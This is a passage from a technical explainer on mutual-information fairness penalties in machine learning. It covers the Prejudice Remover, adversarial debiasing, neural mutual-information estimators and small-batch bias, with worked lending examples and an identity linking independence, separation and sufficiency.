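| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.252 | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.167 | +0.20 | −0.14 |
| Cal | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.172 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Dee | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.172 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.167 | −0.20 | +0.14 |
| Fay | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.252 | −0.10 | +0.08 |

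The contributions add up to 0.494, and dividing by six gives a mutual information of 0.0823 nats. Individual contributions can be negative, but the total can't.

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves two people in group 1 and one in group 0, so the mutual information of the actual decisions is different, at 0.0566 nats. The penalty depends only on the average scores, which can match even when the decisions differ. In the earlier example where both groups have an average score of 0.5 but only group 0's scores vary, the penalty is exactly zero.

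### How the penalty moves a person's score

The last two columns of the table show how strongly each term pushes a person's log-odds up or down during training. The loss pushes by Y − R, the gap between the label and the score. To find the push from the penalty, differentiate the penalty with respect to one person's score. The terms that come from changes in the averages cancel, which leaves

ln[qₐ/(1 − qₐ)] − ln[q/(1 − q)]

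This is the difference between the log-odds of the group's average score and the log-odds of the overall average. It is the same for everyone in the group. Here it is 0.847 for group 1 and −0.847 for group 0. A change in a person's log-odds changes their score by a factor of R(1 − R), so the penalty pushes the log-odds by

−λ R(1 − R) × (the difference above)

The factor R(1 − R) is largest at a score of 0.5 and close to zero for scores near 0 or 1. The penalty therefore mostly moves borderline applicants. It pushes Cal more than twice as strongly as it pushes Ana.

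The penalty doesn't use the person's label. Ben would repay, so the loss pushes his score up, but the penalty pushes it down because his group's average is high. At λ = 1 the loss has the stronger effect. Above about 1.5 the penalty does, and training lowers Ben's score even though he is labelled as a repayer. At the same strength, training starts to raise Eli's score, although Eli would default.

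Training can't change one person's score alone, because everyone in a group shares the same weights. The penalty's push on each person's score changes the weights in proportion to that person's features. If many borderline applicants in group 1 have long job histories, for example, the penalty tends to reduce the weight on job history for that group.

### Why the objective is not convex

The loss and the L2 term are convex functions of the weights, but the mutual information penalty isn't. A convex function of unrestricted weights is either constant or rises without limit in some direction. The penalty varies with the weights but can't exceed H(A), which is 0.693 nats for two groups of equal size.

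Training can stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists further away. The penalty is low when nearly everyone has a high score, when nearly everyone has a low score, or when the groups' average scores match somewhere in between. As λ grows, differences in prediction error between these solutions matter less relative to the penalty, and moving from one to another can require passing through solutions with a large penalty. Kamishima and colleagues report that the method sometimes gets stuck in local minima, and that results on their synthetic data became unstable above λ = 200.

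### The synthetic experiment

Kamishima and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to test whether the Prejudice Remover can distinguish features that depend on the group from those that don't. It contains 20,000 simulated people, randomly assigned to two groups. Each person has a noise value ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. The first feature is x₁ = ε, and the second is x₂ = ε + 1 in group 1 and x₂ = ε − 1 in group 0. The label is positive if x₁ + x₂ is at least zero.

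The two features are equally useful for predicting the label, but only x₂ depends on the group. At λ = 150, the weight on x₂ was smaller in absolute value than the weight on x₁, so the paper concludes that the method tends to ignore group-dependent features.

The printed weights don't support this very well. The weight on x₂ is only about 4% smaller, and it has the opposite sign. Substituting the definitions of x₁ and x₂ shows what the model does with them:

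| | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Constant | Log-odds | Positive decision when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, group 1 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0.06 | 22.7ε + 11.5 | ε > −0.50 |
| λ = 0, group 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | −0.03 | 22.6ε − 11.3 | ε > 0.50 |
| λ = 150, group 1 | 56.1 | −54.1 | 53.6 | 2.0ε − 0.5 | ε > 0.25 |
| λ = 150, group 0 | 55.3 | −53.0 | −53.6 | 2.3ε − 0.6 | ε > 0.26 |

Without the penalty, the model learns the true rule. Members of group 1 get a positive decision when ε is above −0.5, and members of group 0 when ε is above 0.5, so about 69% of group 1 and 31% of group 0 get one. At λ = 150, the two features nearly cancel and the constants remove the one-unit shift between the groups, leaving a small multiple of ε. The threshold on ε is then about the same for both groups, between 0.2 and 0.3 allowing for rounding in the printed weights, and about 40% of each group gets a positive decision.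 Accuracy falls from almost 100% to about 81%.

This interpretation of the printed weights assumes that both features share one noise draw, as the paper's notation indicates. The accuracy results support that assumption. If the draws were separate, the model at λ = 150 would depend on almost exactly their difference, while the label depends on their sum. The difference and the sum are independent, so accuracy would be about 50%, but the paper's accuracy chart for these data goes no lower than 80%.

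So the model uses x₂ heavily and removes only the part that depends on the group. It can do this because each group has its own constant. To achieve parity, a model with one set of weights for everybody would have to ignore x₂ by setting its weight to zero.

This affects the paper's comparison with an older method by Calders and Verwer, which trains a naive Bayes classifier for each group and then adjusts the balance of positive and negative decisions until the groups have equal selection rates. Kamishima and colleagues argue that in credit scoring the older method would raise the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group equally, while theirs can account for each person's capacity to repay. This experiment doesn't show that advantage, though it may exist on other data. Within a group, x₁ + x₂ is 2ε plus or minus one, so both features rank people in the same order. Cutting both groups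 at the same ε is therefore equivalent to adding two points to x₁ + x₂ for everyone in group 0.

The weights also suggest that training hadn't finished. In group 0, weights of 2.3 and 0 with a constant of −0.6 would give every person the same score as the printed weights of 55.3 and −53.0 with a constant of −53.6. Moving from the printed weights to the smaller ones steadily reduces the L2 term and leaves the loss and the fairness penalty unchanged, so the printed solution is not a local minimum. Some of the instability at high penalty strengths may come from stopping the optimiser too early, as well as from local minima, which are the paper's explanation.

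### Neural networks, more attributes and more classes

The Prejudice Remover predicts a yes-or-no label, and its penalty targets only the independence criterion. Liu and colleagues used it as a baseline and found that it made the selection-rate gap very small but left a large gap in equalized odds, because the penalty doesn't measure error rates.

Monnier and colleagues generalise it in their MIFair framework, published in April 2026. They replace the prediction in the penalty with a "benefit" B, which is whatever the chosen fairness metric says should not depend on the group:

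penalty = I(A; B)

For independence, B is the decision, and for equal accuracy, B is whether the decision was correct. For equalized odds, the method calculates the mutual information separately for each true label and takes a weighted sum, with weights that the developer chooses. If each weight is the share of people with that label, the sum is the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ; A | Y).

The calculation still uses average probabilities. For equal accuracy, for example, it takes the probability that the model gives to each person's true label, averages these within each group, and compares the averages. Ben's label is positive and his score is 0.8, so he contributes 0.8. Cal's label is negative and his score is 0.4, so he contributes 0.6.

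A can also combine several attributes. In their experiment on Adult, Monnier and colleagues combined sex, race and relationship status, each with two values, into eight groups. Comparing selection rates directly would require 28 pairwise gaps, but the mutual information is still one number. With more than two classes, the sum simply runs over all of them:

I(A; Ŷ) = Σ πₐ Σ qₐₖ ln(qₐₖ/qₖ)

Here πₐ is the share of people in group a, qₐₖ is the average probability that the model gives to class k in that group, and qₖ is the average over everyone. Monnier and colleagues applied this penalty to a network that predicted whether celebrities in photographs had blond, brown or black hair, with groups defined by sex and by whether the person was labelled chubby. The network's only input was the pixels, so these attributes could not be removed by deleting a column.

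The model is a neural network, which processes the features through layers of adjustable weights. For Adult it had one hidden layer of 16 units, and for photographs it was ResNet18, a standard image network with many more layers. Networks usually train on small random batches of data, which may contain few or no members of a small group. The smallest group in Adult was 2% of the people, so Monnier and colleagues used all 33,916 training cases in every step. They also reduced the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 as λ increased.

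The same penalty strength λ can have different effects in different papers. The MIFair formula sums the loss over everyone but adds the mutual information only once, without multiplying it by the number of people. With this formula, the penalty would be negligible at the strengths of 0.01 to 100 used for selection rates on Adult. The software presumably averages the loss, which would give λ the same meaning as in the Prejudice Remover. Summing the loss instead would require a λ about 34,000 times larger for the same effect.

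### A second network that guesses the group

Another way to penalise dependence is to train a second model, called an adversary or discriminator, to predict each person's group from the classifier's prediction. The classifier is trained to predict the label well while making the adversary's predictions inaccurate. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed this for classification and regression in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), and also applied it to gender stereotypes in word analogies.

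Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, proved how the adversary relates to mutual information:

I(Ŷ; A) = H(A) − (the lowest average loss that any adversary can reach)

The adversary's loss is the cross-entropy of its predictions of the group. For the lender with 200 applicants, the best adversary gives group 1 the probabilities calculated earlier, 62.5% after an approval and about 38.5% after a refusal. Its average loss is 0.664 nats, which is 0.0291 below H(A).

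Training alternates between the two models. The adversary takes a step to reduce its own loss, and then the classifier takes a step to reduce

prediction loss + λ × (H(A) − adversary's loss)

The theorem holds only for the best possible adversary. If the lender's adversary has learned to output only 55% and 45%, its loss is 0.674 and the estimated mutual information is 0.0191, about a third too low. *PASS* (2025), a paper on protecting private attributes, proves that the shortfall is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of group membership and the adversary's guesses. A weak adversary can therefore fail to identify the group when a stronger one still could.

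The adversary has an advantage over the Prejudice Remover because it uses each person's score rather than only the group averages. In the example where both groups average 0.5, a flexible enough adversary learns to identify everyone's group, so the penalty is 0.693 nats instead of zero.

The original method of Zhang and colleagues also changes the direction of the classifier's training steps. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of fairness methods in credit scoring, gives the rule. If g is the gradient of the prediction loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, the classifier steps against

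g − proj(g onto h) − αh

where α is the fairness strength. Subtracting the projection removes any part of the step that would help or hurt the adversary, and the last term then moves the classifier in the direction that hurts it. Without the projection, a step that greatly improves predictions might also help the adversary. Roh and colleagues left the projection out because it made their training less stable.

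Their experiments used sex as the sensitive attribute and measured fairness by the ratio of selection rates. On COMPAS, ordinary logistic regression had a ratio of 0.465 and an accuracy of 0.674. With their fairness adversary alone, the ratio rose to 0.846 and accuracy was 0.678. On Adult, the full FR-Train method reached a ratio of 0.828 with an accuracy of 0.824, while the version with the projection reached 0.850 with an accuracy of 0.767. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because the full method also has a second adversary that uses a small set of trusted data to detect tampering with the training labels.

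An adversary can also take the values in a hidden layer of the classifier as input. *FairITR*, a November 2026 paper on choosing among several treatments for each person, does this because the hidden layer usually has more dimensions than the output. If nothing in the hidden layer reveals the group, no decision computed from it can depend on the group. This requirement is stricter than parity of the final decisions, so it may remove information that the classifier could have used without making its decisions unequal.

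Monnier and colleagues used average probabilities instead of an adversary because an adversary takes more computation, can make training unstable and can underestimate mutual information. Neither method is ideal for yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold, because the averages can miss differences between groups that affect decisions, and an adversary can penalise differences in scores that never change a decision.

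### The method in current software

AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit originally from IBM, includes both the Prejudice Remover and adversarial debiasing. As of October 2026, the latest version on PyPI was 0.6.1, released in April 2024 according to piwheels' *aif360* page. The toolkit officially supports Python 3.8 to 3.11.

AIF360's Prejudice Remover runs a modified copy of the 2012 research program. In the source code of an earlier version, AIF360 writes the training data to a temporary file, runs the program as a separate process and reads the predictions back. It handles one sensitive attribute at a time and reduces it to "privileged" or not. If a developer declares both sex and race as sensitive but selects sex for the penalty, the software removes race from the features. The training loss then has no penalty for racial gaps, although other features can still reveal race.

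AIF360's documentation still describes a regularised logistic regression with a single sensitive attribute and a default penalty strength of 1, which is probably too weak for many uses. On the Adult dataset, Kamishima and colleagues found that even a strength of 5 left about three quarters of the original gap in selection rates.

Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.mitigation.PrejudiceRemover* is another implementation for two groups. It lets the user start training from zero weights, random weights, or the weights of ordinary logistic regressions, fitted either once to everyone or separately to each group. Because the objective isn't convex, this choice can affect the final classifier, so a developer comparing penalty strengths should use the same starting method throughout.

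## Estimating mutual information during training

The mutual information that training minimises usually differs from the value an auditor later computes from the decisions. For the six applicants, the training value was 0.0823 nats and the auditor's was 0.0566, because the penalty uses probabilities instead of decisions. Training a neural network often adds further error, because the penalty is estimated from a small batch of people or with a second network.

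### Why training uses probabilities

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, uses the slope of the objective with respect to each weight. When a classifier makes decisions with a threshold, a tiny change in a weight nearly always leaves every decision the same, so the slope of the decisions' mutual information is zero. For example, if the threshold is 0.50 and an applicant's score rises from 0.30 to 0.49, the lender still refuses the loan and the mutual information doesn't change. At 0.50 the decision flips and the mutual information jumps, so the slope is undefined there.

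Training without gradients is possible but slow. *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation* (Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues, 2026) compares the running time of gradient descent on a smooth penalty with that of a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 200 networks and repeatedly recombines and mutates the best of them. With 50,000 simulated people, the genetic algorithm took almost 15 hours and gradient descent took 47 minutes. With 500,000 people, the genetic algorithm took more than 18 days and gradient descent took about 12 hours.

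The smooth penalty, like the Prejudice Remover's, replaces each decision Ŷ with a random decision Ỹ that is "approve" with probability R. The resulting mutual information, I(Ỹ; A), is the "soft" value, and I(Ŷ; A) is the "hard" value.

Whether the hard or soft value matters more depends on how people use the classifier. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, notes that most fairness definitions and software concern hard decisions, but that scores may matter more when a human makes the final decision and can consult them. Even then, the soft value is incomplete because it depends only on each group's average score, while the human sees every individual score.

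### How far the soft and hard values can differ

Here are two invented classifiers, each with two groups of equal size and a threshold of 0.5.

| Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 0 | Approved (group 1, group 0) | Soft value | Hard value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.55 | 80% at 0.45, 20% at 0.95 | 100%, 20% | 0 | 0.423 |
| All 0.95 | All 0.55 | 100%, 100% | 0.119 | 0 |

In the first row both groups have an average score of 0.55, so the penalty is zero even though the approval rates differ by 80 percentage points. In the second row everyone gets a loan, but the penalty is large. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) similarly warns that lowering a penalty on average scores doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in decisions.

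Incremona and colleagues state that, for models that don't see A, the soft value never exceeds the hard value and is lower by at most the largest binary entropy of any prediction. Binary entropy, written H_b(R), is the entropy of a coin toss that comes up "approve" with probability R. It is 0.693 nats when R is 0.5 and zero when R is 0 or 1.

The second row of the table contradicts the first result. A model could produce those scores without seeing A, by using a feature that differs between the groups. The paper's proof uses the data-processing inequality, I(Z; A) ≤ I(W; A), which holds if A affects Z only through W. To apply it here, the group would have to affect the coin toss only through the decision. But the coin toss depends on the score, and approved people in one group can have higher scores than approved people in the other. The inequality does prove that the soft and hard values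 are both at most I(R; A), because both come from the score. The soft value also can't exceed the hard one if the average score among approved people is the same in every group, and so is the average among refused people.

The limit on the shortfall is correct for a threshold of 0.5, and the data-processing inequality gives the first step of a proof:

I(Ŷ; A) ≤ I(Ŷ, Ỹ; A) = I(Ỹ; A) + I(Ŷ; A | Ỹ) ≤ I(Ỹ; A) + H(Ŷ | Ỹ)

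The decision alone can't reveal more about the group than the decision and the coin toss together. The equality splits that joint information into what the coin toss reveals and what the decision adds. The decision can't add more than the uncertainty that remains about it once the coin toss is known, H(Ŷ | Ỹ).

That leaves H(Ŷ | Ỹ). The coin toss and whether it differs from the decision together determine the decision, so H(Ŷ | Ỹ) is at most H_b(e), where e is the probability that the two differ. With a threshold of 0.5, a person's coin toss differs from their decision with probability R or 1 − R, whichever is smaller, and e is the average of these probabilities. The average can't exceed the largest of them, which is at most one half. Binary entropy increases with probability up to one half, so H_b(e) is at most the largest H_b(R).

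The limit can fail at other thresholds. Suppose the threshold is 0.96, everyone in group 1 scores 0.97 and everyone in group 0 scores 0.95. The hard value is 0.693 nats and the soft value is about 0.001, but the largest binary entropy is 0.199.

Even at 0.5, the limit is too loose to be reassuring. A single applicant with a score of 0.5 raises it to 0.693 nats, the maximum mutual information between any decision and membership in two groups of equal size. H_b(e) is a tighter limit because it uses the average, but if coin tosses and decisions differ for 5% of people, it is still 0.199 nats, far above the mutual information of around 0.01 in these experiments.

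### The gap that Incremona and colleagues measured

Incremona and colleagues also measured the gap between the soft and hard values on simulated data. Their objective is (1 − α) times the prediction loss plus α times the penalty, and they used α = 0.7, which corresponds to λ = 2.3. They sorted the test cases into six bins by prediction entropy and compared the two values within each bin. In the low-entropy bins, the soft value was typically less than 2% below the hard value. In the highest-entropy bins, it was about 20 to 25% below.

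This comparison could hardly have shown a soft value above the hard one, because everyone's score within a narrow entropy bin is close to either r or 1 − r for some r. The coin toss therefore reverses every decision with about the same probability, and in that special case the soft value can't be higher. The two groups in the second row of the table would fall into different bins.

The 25% shortfall is also smaller than one would expect for scores near the threshold. If everyone in a bin scores 0.6 or 0.4, the groups' average scores differ by only a fifth as much as their approval rates. Mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so the soft value should be about 4% of the hard one, a shortfall of 96%. A shortfall of 25% would require confident scores of about 0.93 and 0.07. Developers therefore shouldn't treat 25% as a ceiling for other models.

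By the same arithmetic, training can lower the penalty without changing any decision. If scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.6 and 0.4, the soft value falls to about a sixteenth of what it was. Less confident scores worsen the cross-entropy loss, which limits this effect, but a strong penalty can outweigh that loss. Incremona and colleagues point out that the penalty is least reliable when one group has more people near the threshold than another. It can then underestimate the dependence, which shifts training towards accuracy.

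Other smooth substitutes have the same problem to different degrees. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls the difference between a smooth measure of parity and the true one the "surrogate-fairness gap", and finds that it tends to be larger for unbounded functions. A common penalty on covariance is unbounded because it in effect uses the model's raw output in place of the decision. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) notes that the advantage of this penalty is convexity. But one applicant with log-odds of 9 can cancel out nine applicants with log-odds of −1, giving an average of zero when only one in ten gets a loan. A sigmoid keeps each person's contribution between 0 and 1. A steeper sigmoid is closer to a threshold, but its slope is almost zero for most people, which was the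 original difficulty.

### Averaging over dropout

A soft penalty also treats the network's confidence as accurate, but neural networks are often overconfident. Incremona and colleagues tried to correct for this with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. For each batch, they ran the network ten times with a dropout rate of 20%, computed the penalty each time and averaged the results. They computed the prediction loss with the whole network. After training, they averaged the scores from several dropout runs before applying the threshold.

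Mutual information is a convex function of the scores, so the average penalty is never lower than the penalty for the averaged scores. Suppose one run gives average scores of 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, and another run gives the reverse. Each run has a penalty of 0.0823 nats, but the averaged scores are 0.5 in both groups, so their penalty is zero.

The paper concludes that its penalty may overestimate dependence in the final predictions but never underestimates it. This is true of the averaged probabilities but not of the decisions. If every run produced the scores in the table's first row, the average penalty would be zero, but the approval rates would still differ by 80 points.

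Dropout helped in tests at α = 0.7. Measured bias fell as the number of runs per batch rose to about ten, with little improvement after that. Dropout rates of 20 to 35% reduced bias with a modest loss of accuracy, while rates of 50% or more damaged the network without reducing bias further. Ten extra runs per batch can make training take up to eleven times as much computation.

### Lower and upper bounds from a second network

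Group averages are enough to estimate mutual information for a yes-or-no prediction, but not for a hidden layer, which may consist of hundreds of continuous values. To remove group information from a hidden layer, many methods train a second network to estimate the mutual information. The adversary described earlier is one example, and its estimate is a lower bound on the true value.

MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimation, also gives a lower bound. Its second network, the critic, assigns a number g to each pair of a prediction and a group. Some pairs are real and others are shuffled, so that the group belongs to a different person. For any critic,

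I(R; A) ≥ (average of g over real pairs) − ln(average of eᵍ over shuffled pairs)

MINE trains the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible. A critic that gives every pair the same number produces an estimate of zero, whatever the true mutual information is.

A lower bound is useful for raising mutual information, because the true value must be at least as high as the estimate. Fairness requires lowering mutual information, and Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, argue that minimising a lower bound does not guarantee a meaningful reduction in the true value. The classifier can lower the estimate by producing predictions that the critic handles badly, without removing any group information.

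Frequent retraining of the second model doesn't fully solve this. Steinberg and colleagues fit a simple classifier that predicts the group from the score. A formula gives its best weights directly, so it is never out of date. But a classifier whose only input is the score can detect that one group scores higher, but not that one group's scores are more spread out. It would need an extra input, such as the squared score, to detect a difference in spread.

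Guo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, describe two further weaknesses of mutual information estimators. The variance of estimators such as MINE grows exponentially with the true mutual information. InfoNCE is more stable but can't produce an estimate above ln K, where K is the number of comparison pairs. Both weaknesses matter less for fairness, because mutual information with the group can't exceed the group's entropy, H(A).

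Upper bounds avoid the problem in principle, since the true value must be below them. The best known is the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, from *CLUB* (2020), which names fairness as one of its intended uses. It needs a helper model q(a | r) that predicts the group from the prediction:

CLUB = (average of ln q(a | r) over real pairs) − (average of ln q(a | r) over shuffled pairs)

If the helper gives the true probabilities, CLUB equals the mutual information plus a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so CLUB is never less than the mutual information. For the lender with 200 applicants, CLUB with this helper is 0.059 nats, about twice the true mutual information of 0.0291 nats.

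The guarantee no longer holds if the helper is poor. If the helper is as weak as the earlier adversary that output only 55% and 45%, the formula gives 0.024 nats, which is below the true value. A helper that ignores the decision gives zero, just as a useless critic does. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factor Disentanglement for Recommendation in Various Context Scenarios* (2025) therefore alternates between fitting the helper and training the main model to reduce the bound while the helper is frozen.

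Elhabebe and colleagues compared CLUB with their own estimator in a system that detects glaucoma from retinal images. They applied the penalty to the image features, and the sensitive attributes were race, gender, ethnicity and language. Their estimator learns a "dictionary" of 64 typical feature vectors, describes each image by its similarity to each entry, and calculates mutual information from the average similarities in each group. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen patient with glaucoma gets a higher score than one without.

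| Estimator | Selection-rate gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUB | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 11.8 ± 6.5 | 73.1 ± 1.2 |
| Dictionary | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 74.0 ± 3.0 |

The dictionary did better on average, but the ranges overlap and there were only three runs. The full system also trains adversaries alongside either estimator. The comparison doesn't test the argument against lower bounds, because it includes neither MINE nor InfoNCE. That argument also applies to the dictionary, whose estimate is also a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The similarities are computed from the features, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more group information than the features do.

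### Chance differences in small batches

Even a fair classifier seems slightly unfair in a finite sample. Suppose that both groups have a true selection rate of 50% and a batch contains 50 people from each. The observed rates will usually differ by several points, and a gap in either direction makes the estimated mutual information positive. The plug-in estimate, which uses the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, is therefore too high on average.

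The approximation for small gaps gives the size of this error. If two groups with shares π and 1 − π have the same true rate p, the squared gap Δ² in a sample of N people averages about p(1 − p) / (Nπ(1 − π)). Substituting this into π(1 − π)Δ² / (2p(1 − p)) gives 1/(2N), or 0.005 nats for the batch of 100.

The general formula for hard labels is

average overestimate ≈ (groups − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N)

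*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves that the plug-in estimate of mutual information is biased upward, using the biases of the entropies. Mutual information equals the entropy of the groups plus the entropy of the classes minus the entropy of their combinations. A plug-in estimate of entropy is too low by about (number of categories − 1)/(2N), where N is the number of samples. The combinations have the most categories, so their entropy is the most underestimated, and subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too high.

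With eight groups, two classes and a batch of 256, the overestimate is 7/512, or about 0.014 nats. Monnier and colleagues report a mutual information of 0.0037 on Adult with eight groups before applying any penalty, so chance differences would contribute more than three times as much as the real ones. The smallest group, at 2% of the data, would have about five people in a typical batch.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* treats the upward error as an advantage over adversaries, because an overestimate is the safer mistake. That is reasonable for an audit, but in training, a penalty that mostly reflects chance pushes the weights towards closing gaps that exist only in the current batch. These pushes partly cancel over many batches, but they make training noisier.

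Using probabilities reduces the overestimate. Hard labels vary from person to person even when everyone has the same score, as coin tosses do, and averaging the scores directly leaves this variation out. For two classes and independent groups, the overestimate becomes approximately

(groups − 1)/(2N) × Var(R) / (q(1 − q))

where q is the average score and Var(R) the variance of the scores. The last factor is 1 when all scores are 0 or 1, and zero when everyone has the same score. In the table below, half the people score 0.3 and half 0.7, which makes the factor 0.16.

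| People in the batch | Overestimate with hard labels | Overestimate with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0137 | 0.0022 |
| 1,024 | 0.0034 | 0.0005 |
| 4,096 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| 33,916 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

With hard labels, the overestimate is the same for every classifier, but with probabilities it depends on their values. The penalty therefore slightly rewards a network for giving everyone similar probabilities, even when the groups are already equal.

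The last row is the size of the Adult training set, which Monnier and colleagues used as a single batch. Batches this large may not be possible with larger networks. Elhabebe and colleagues used batches of 32 images with 64 dictionary entries. With hard labels and two groups, the formula would give almost 1 nat, above the maximum possible value of 0.693, so it no longer applies. The soft similarities reduce the error, but an estimate with twice as many categories as images is likely to be very noisy.

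Incremona and colleagues trained with batches of 256, and their census data had eight groups, formed from sex and four age bands. They made a single count, over the whole training set, of how often each combination of features occurs in each group, and took only the current scores from each batch. This removes batch noise from the group sizes, but the average scores still depend on who is in the batch, so some of the error remains. When the full data aren't available, they suggest a moving average of the estimates from successive batches.

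They also smooth the counts with a kernel, because many combinations of features occur only once or never. The smoothed count for each combination includes its eight nearest neighbours in the data, with less weight on neighbours that differ in more features. Over the full dataset, smoothing is less necessary than this rarity suggests, because adding up the unsmoothed combinations gives exactly each group's average score, however rare the individual combinations are. Smoothing reduces noise but can also hide real dependence by mixing people who differ in the feature that reveals their group. At α = 0.7, a kernel width of 1 to 1.5 gave the least bias. A width of 0.25 gave more bias and slightly lower accuracy, and a width of 2 was slightly worse on both.

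An auditor can subtract the expected overestimate from a final measurement on hard decisions. Subtracting it during training would have no effect, because a constant doesn't change the gradient. The correction also needs enough people in each cell of the table. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of the information inside neural networks, the correction worked when there were few cells relative to the data. With too many cells, it gave values as low as −2.2 nats, even though mutual information cannot be negative.

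## One equation that links three fairness criteria

A penalty on the mutual information between score and group also affects error rates and precision. Part of that effect follows from algebra alone, because one equation links the violations of the three criteria, which are I(R; A) for independence, I(R; A | Y) for separation, and I(Y; A | R) for sufficiency. The relations below apply equally to decisions, which the worked examples use.

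### Two decompositions

The chain rule for mutual information says that two variables together tell us about a third what one of them tells alone, plus what the other adds once the first is known. The order doesn't matter, so the information that score and group give about the label can be written in two ways:

I(Y; R, A) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; A | R) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; R | A)

Solving for the sufficiency term gives a decomposition that Hertweck and Räz use:

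I(Y; A | R) = −I(Y; R) + I(Y; R | A) + I(Y; A)

sufficiency = −accuracy + balance + legacy

The same steps, applied to what label and group tell about the score, give

I(R; A | Y) = −I(Y; R) + I(Y; R | A) + I(R; A)

separation = −accuracy + balance + independence

"Accuracy" here means the information the score gives about the label, not the share of correct decisions. "Balance" is the same information measured within each group and averaged. "Legacy" is the dependence between label and group. It doesn't involve R, so no change to the classifier affects it.

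For the lender with 200 applicants, accuracy is 0.1203 nats, balance is 0.1062 and legacy is 0.0201. Sufficiency is then −0.1203 + 0.1062 + 0.0201 = 0.0060, and separation is −0.1203 + 0.1062 + 0.0291 = 0.0150, as calculated earlier.

Hertweck and Räz point out that a more accurate classifier isn't necessarily fairer by both criteria, even though accuracy has a minus sign in both formulas. A change that raises accuracy can also raise balance, and the two effects can cancel.

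### The identity

Subtracting one decomposition from the other removes accuracy and balance:

I(R; A | Y) + I(Y; A) = I(Y; A | R) + I(R; A)

separation + legacy = sufficiency + independence

Both sides equal the information that the score and label together give about the group. For the lender, 0.0150 + 0.0201 and 0.0060 + 0.0291 both equal 0.0351. Steinberg and colleagues had already used this relation in 2020 to simplify computation. They calculated their sufficiency penalty as the separation penalty minus the independence penalty, dropping I(Y; A), a constant that does not affect training.

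I(Y; A) depends only on the groups' sizes and base rates. In the Adult dataset, women make up a third of the records, and the base rate is 30% for men and 11% for women, so the overall rate is 23.7%. The label's entropy is 0.5472 nats overall and averages 0.5227 nats within the two groups, so I(Y; A) is the difference, 0.0245 nats. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, measured 0.037 bits, or 0.026 nats.

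With that term fixed, any two of the violations determine the third. If training lowers the independence violation by 0.01 nats, then either separation improves, or sufficiency gets worse, or both, and the changes have to add up to 0.01. Hamman and Dutta state what happens when one criterion holds exactly:

- If independence holds, the sufficiency violation equals the separation violation plus I(Y; A).
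- If sufficiency holds, the independence violation equals the separation violation plus I(Y; A).
- If separation holds, the independence and sufficiency violations add up to I(Y; A), so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

Hamman and Dutta divide the information about the group into four non-negative parts: one that is only in the prediction, one only in the label, one in both, and one that appears only when prediction and label are combined. Independence and separation both depend on the part that is only in the prediction, so removing it improves both. Separation and sufficiency both depend on the combined part. In an extreme example of the combined part, an employer hires the qualified applicants from one group and the unqualified ones from the other. If half of each group is qualified, the hiring rates are equal and independence holds, but separation and sufficiency fail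 as badly as they can.

### Which pairs can hold together

Suppose the base rates differ, so that I(Y; A) is above zero.

If independence and sufficiency both held, the right side of the identity would be zero. The left side is at least I(Y; A), so no classifier can satisfy both.

For independence and separation, the identity only says that the sufficiency violation must equal I(Y; A). A further step shows what such a classifier looks like. Let b₁ and b₀ be the base rates of the two groups, g₊(r) the probability of score r among people with a positive label, and g₋(r) the probability among people with a negative one. Under separation, g₊ and g₋ are the same in both groups. The overall probability of score r is therefore b₁g₊(r) + (1 − b₁)g₋(r) in group 1 and b₀g₊(r) + (1 − b₀)g₋(r) in group 0. Independence makes these equal, and subtracting them gives

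(b₁ − b₀)(g₊(r) − g₋(r)) = 0

Since the base rates differ, g₊ and g₋ must be identical, so the score carries no information about the label. A constant classifier and a lottery that ignores the applicants' features both satisfy this condition.

This argument holds only for a yes-or-no label. Suppose instead that loans can end in full repayment, late repayment or default, and that defaults are equally common in both groups but late repayments aren't. A classifier that identifies every default but doesn't distinguish the other two outcomes is useful and satisfies both independence and separation.

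For separation and sufficiency, the identity says that the independence violation must equal I(Y; A). Let f(R) be the share of positive labels among people with score R, which under sufficiency is the same in both groups. The average of f(R) in each group is its base rate. Under separation, the average of f(R) among people with positive labels is the same number in both groups, m₊, and likewise m₋ among people with negative labels. So

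b₁ = b₁m₊ + (1 − b₁)m₋

b₀ = b₀m₊ + (1 − b₀)m₋

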